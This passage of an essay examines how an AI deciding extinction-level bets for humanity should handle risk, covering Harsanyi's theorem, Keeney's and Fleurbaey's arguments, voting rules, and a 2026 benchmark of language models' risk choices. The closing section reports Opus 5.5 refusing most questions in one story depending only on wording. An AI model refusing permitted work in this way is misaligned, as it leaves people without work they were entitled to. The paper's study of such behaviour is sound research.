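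*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) applies Thoma's three positions to AI agents and distinguishes two relationships between an agent and its user. A *proxy agent*, such as an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* only has to produce good results, so its developers can set its attitude to risk or limit it tightly. Financial advisers often work this way, choosing a mixture of investments that a client would find too risky if they judged each investment separately.

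Both models are hard to extend to a decision for all of humanity. On the tool model, a company's engineers would decide how likely extinction must be before the AI refuses a bet. On the proxy model, the AI would have to represent eight billion people with different attitudes to risk. Most of them are probably risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments with money by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% risk-neutral and 6–15% risk-seeking, depending on the stakes. But they warn that estimates for individuals vary with the method and the context, and nobody has run such an experiment with bets on humanity's survival.

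### Harsanyi's theorem

If the AI has to represent everyone, it needs a way to combine their preferences. The best-known argument about how to do so is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a decider who ranks lotteries on behalf of a fixed group of people, using the same probabilities as they do, and it has three premises:

- *Rational individuals*: each person's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
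- *A rational decider*: the decider's preferences between the same lotteries also meet them.
- *Pareto*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the decider. If nobody thinks the first is worse and someone thinks it is better, the decider prefers it.

Harsanyi proved that the decider must then maximise the expected value of a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ,

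where *u*₁ is the first person's utility, *a*₁ is a positive weight, and so on. The first two premises mean that everyone, including the decider, maximises expected utility. Pareto means that the decider's valuation can depend only on how good the lottery is for each person. The only way to satisfy all three is to add up people's expected utilities, each multiplied by a constant.

This means the decider cannot add risk aversion of its own. Suppose everyone values each year of life equally, and so would accept the doubling bet at a 60% chance of survival. An AI that maximised the expected square root of total life-years would require a 71% chance, so it would refuse the bet even though everyone prefers to accept. If people are cautious enough to require 71% themselves, an AI that maximises the sum of their expected utilities will require 71% too. Under the theorem, the AI can therefore be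 risk-averse about life-years only if the people it decides for are.

People's preferences about risk do not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Suppose half of humanity values every year equally and the other half has square-root utility, with extinction at zero for everyone. If we assign 40 years a utility of 1 for each person and add up the utilities, the break-even survival chance in the long-life bet is 4.9%. If we assign 1,400 years a utility of 1 instead, the break-even chance rises to 9.9%. Both scales represent the same preferences, so an AI would have to compare how much different people stand to gain before it could choose a scale.

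Philosophers and economists have attacked each of the premises. The second requires the decider to satisfy Independence, and some think this makes the decider ignore fairness. If one of two people must be harmed, tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one, but a decider who satisfies Independence and thinks the two outcomes equally bad must think the coin toss no better. This matters less for an extinction bet, which exposes everyone to the same risk of death. Pareto is less convincing when people disagree about the facts. Everyone might want a bet, half of them because they overestimate the odds of winning and half because they overestimate the prize. Harsanyi's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that everyone has the same probabilities.

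The first premise causes more trouble. If people weight bad outcomes more heavily, as Buchak allows, the AI may have to choose between respecting their unanimous preference and getting a result that is certain to be better. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites several proofs of this conflict, and a small example shows how it arises. A coin decides how many years Ann and Bob have left:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
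|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 43, Bob 0 | Ann 43, Bob 90 |
| B | Ann 0, Bob 44 | Ann 90, Bob 44 |

Ann is risk-averse, with *r*(*p*) = *p*². She values plan B at 22.5 years, so she prefers the certain 43 in plan A. Bob is risk-neutral and also prefers plan A, which gives him 45 years on average instead of 44. But if we ignore who gets which number of years, plan B differs from plan A only in giving one person an extra year, whichever way the coin lands. An impartial decider who compared the outcomes would therefore choose plan B, although Ann and Bob both prefer plan A.

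The conflict arises because the plans put the risk on different people. If Ann and Bob always lived equally long, they would both prefer any plan that was better for both of them however the coin landed. An extinction bet that gave everyone the same number of years would also avoid the conflict.

### Eighty million expected deaths

Harsanyi's theorem implies that the following two dangers to a population of eight billion are equally bad, which many people find hard to accept. In the first, each person faces a separate 1% risk of death. In the second, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does. Both cause 80 million deaths on average, but in the first the number of deaths is almost certain to be within 40,000 of that average.

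Suppose humanity faces either a 1% risk that everyone dies together or a separate 1% risk for each person. Each person's chance of dying is the same, so people who care only about their own survival are indifferent between the two. By the Pareto principle, the AI must be indifferent too. Most people would feel that the common risk is much worse, and an AI could share that view if it were risk-averse about the number of survivors. But an AI that maximised the expected square root of that number would accept a separate risk of up to 1.99% for each person to remove the 1% common risk. At that limit, it would nearly double everyone's chance of dying and almost certainly kill about 159 million people. People who cared only about their own survival would all object.

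In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney published another problem with disliking catastrophes. Suppose one person is certain to die and a second is perfectly safe, so there will be exactly one death. A decider could instead share the danger equally by giving each person an independent 50% risk. There would then be a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two. The average is still one death, but the number is now uncertain. A decider who judges results only by the number of deaths, and is risk-averse about them, must therefore prefer to let one person bear the whole danger, and would have to be risk-seeking about deaths to prefer sharing it.

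Keeney's result shows that a decider who looks only at the number of deaths can't be both averse to catastrophes and fair, in the sense of always wanting to equalise separate risks. By the same reasoning, such a decider, if fair, would have to prefer the 1% chance that everyone dies to the near-certain loss of 80 million people. A decider can avoid this conflict by also caring directly about who bears the risk.

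The economist Marc Fleurbaey also favoured common risks, but for a different reason. In a 2010 paper he proposed that a decider should find, for each possible final outcome, the equal level of welfare for everyone that would be just as good, and then take the expected value of those levels. An outcome in which some live and others die is worse because it is unequal. When everyone has the same fate, there is no inequality to correct for, so the decider follows people's shared attitude to risk.

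Suppose everyone has 40 years left and each year counts equally, and the decider uses square roots to measure how bad inequality is. The separate 1% risks are then as good as 39.2 years for everyone, while the common risk is worth 39.6 years. The decider prefers the common risk and would accept up to a 1.99% chance of extinction to avoid the separate risks. This is the reverse of the trade made by the AI that was risk-averse about survivors. Many people would find it just as objectionable, but the decider is giving weight to the complaint of the 80 million who die while everyone else lives on.

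All of these calculations count extinction only as eight billion deaths. If each person values humanity's survival after their own death as much as 40 more years of life, they lose the equivalent of 0.8 expected years under the common risk and only 0.4 under the separate risks. Everyone would then prefer the separate risks, as would an AI that added up their utilities. On an impersonal view, the gap could be far larger. With the earlier figure of 10,000 future years per living person, the common risk loses about 100 expected years per person, roughly 250 times as much as the separate risks, assuming that a population 1% smaller would have just as large a future.

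An AI can therefore treat extinction as far worse than the same expected number of separate deaths without any extra risk aversion, provided it counts what people lose when humanity ends, including things they care about besides their own lives. Counting future people requires going beyond Harsanyi's original theorem, which assumes a fixed population, because extinction determines whether future people exist at all.

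### Who gains from betting early

People also disagree because they stand to gain different amounts. The earlier calculations used the average of 40 remaining years of life for everyone, but the number varies from person to person. The next table gives the break-even survival chance for people who want to maximise their own expected years.

| Years left if humanity refuses | Bet doubles remaining years | Bet adds 40 years | Bet gives everyone 1,400 years |
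|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 2.9% |
| 70 | 50% | 64% | 5.0% |

When a win gives everyone the same number of extra years, or the same total lifespan, people close to death should accept much worse odds than others should. They also have more reason to bet soon. Suppose the long-life bet has a 70% chance of success today and will have a 90% chance in ten years. Betting now gives everyone 980 expected years. If humanity waits, a young woman with a 1% chance of dying in the meantime can expect more than 1,240 years. An old man with a 70% chance of dying in the meantime can expect fewer than 390, so he should want to bet now.

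Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, an early launch of superintelligence is better for people who are old, sick, poor or miserable, and a later one is better for people who are safe and comfortable. Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. He argues that this would favour an earlier launch, because the worst off have less to lose and, if they are old or ill, less time to wait.

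The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think a life is more or less complete at about 70 and that living much longer adds little. On that view, the young are worse off, since they might never reach 70, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now often means illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how much they would value another thousand years.

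An AI could not learn what everyone wants by asking, because some of the people affected can't answer. Nearly a third of humanity is under 18, and babies are too young to have an opinion about extinction. Future people can't be consulted, and whether they will exist depends on the decision. A trustee could speak for them, but would need to know whether they have any claim to be born, and on a person-affecting view they have none.

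### Votes, vetoes and asking people

Some people who can answer will refuse the bet at any odds, so giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban. But people who would die without the bet never consented to a ban either. A defender of the veto can reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which has some force when the bet itself would kill people. But the veto would rule out any risk of extinction, however small, if even one person objected.

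A majority vote avoids this, but it ignores how much each voter stands to lose. Suppose 60% of people have 20 years left and 40% have 70, so that the average is 40. The AI can offer a bet that has a 45% chance of giving everyone 40 more years and otherwise kills everyone. The first group's expected years would rise from 20 to 27, so the bet would win the vote. The second group's would fall from 70 to 49.5. The average would fall from 40 to 36, so an AI maximising the sum of everyone's expected years would reject the bet that the majority accepted.

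A two-thirds rule would block this bet, but also some better ones. At a 55% chance of survival, the average would rise to 44 years, yet the younger group would still vote no. At most, a high threshold makes it harder for one group to gamble with another's lives. This seems worth some missed opportunities if humanity can vote again later, but less so if the offer won't be repeated.

The AI could also only explain the options and leave the decision to humans. It would then not need its own attitude to risk for the final choice, and people could raise objections it had overlooked. Thoma distinguishes between blaming someone after a harm and making someone responsible for preventing it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to blame or compensate, so people have to exercise control before the AI acts.

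Asking people does not make the AI neutral, though. People's attitudes to risk depend heavily on how a choice is worded, and people tend to be more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices. The AI might get a different answer if it described the long-life bet as giving up 40 safe years than if it described it as a chance to escape ageing. Someone also has to decide who may vote, what majority is enough and what the AI should do if the answer comes too late. People could settle all of this before any offer arrives, when nobody yet knows which side a given rule would favour.

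### How current models choose

Developers need to know an AI's actual attitude to risk, whatever that attitude ought to be. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, 2026) tested nine language models by offering them a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the model values as much as the gamble. Because the offers were whole numbers, a risk-neutral model that switches to the sure amount at 10 tokens scores about 9.5. Lower scores indicate risk aversion.

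OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards risk neutrality, from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. But the models differ in how they choose for others. The next table gives some of the scores from tests in which the researchers told a model that it was choosing for itself, for a human or for another AI.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
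| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The first four models are more cautious for a human than for themselves, which is roughly what deferring to a typical person would require. GPT-5.6 Sol is equally cautious for both. The researchers also linked the tokens to consequences, such as money for a human or computing power for an AI. This produced 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 of them towards more caution.

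Mikaelson and colleagues then put the gambles into 13 realistic stories, about subjects such as crops, medicine and how much freedom an AI should have. Most of the models they compared stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the stories. In one of these, a teachers' pension fund could take a sure return or gamble on a higher one. In one reply, Opus 5 justified the sure return partly by saying that the teachers had not consented to the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its choice.

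They suggest that newer models are more consistent because they calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models could usually do the calculation too, but they more often let the details of the story override it. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This is worrying if the details include someone's refusal to take part.

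Opus 5 is an exception to the trend towards consistency. In the paper's figures, its certainty equivalent varied by about 0.3 tokens when the researchers repeated the same question, compared with less than 0.04 for the other three models in that test. The paper's text nevertheless describes Opus 5 as more stable than the other leading models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In the story about an AI's freedom, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did, so it seems to have been reacting more to the wording than to the risk.

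All the gambles had even odds, and the researchers did not separate a dislike of risk from the belief that each extra token or dollar is worth less than the last. They write that most earlier tests covered only financial choices and relied on models' statements about what they would do. They cite Gu and colleagues (2025) and Slama and colleagues (2026) as evidence that such statements poorly predict how models behave as agents.

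Even within these tests, a model's choices at low stakes did not predict its choices at high ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected amount for certainty. The share Claude Sonnet 5 would give up rose from 10% to 24% over the same range, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B hardly changed. None of the gambles put human survival at stake, so the results can't be used to predict which extinction bets these models would accept.
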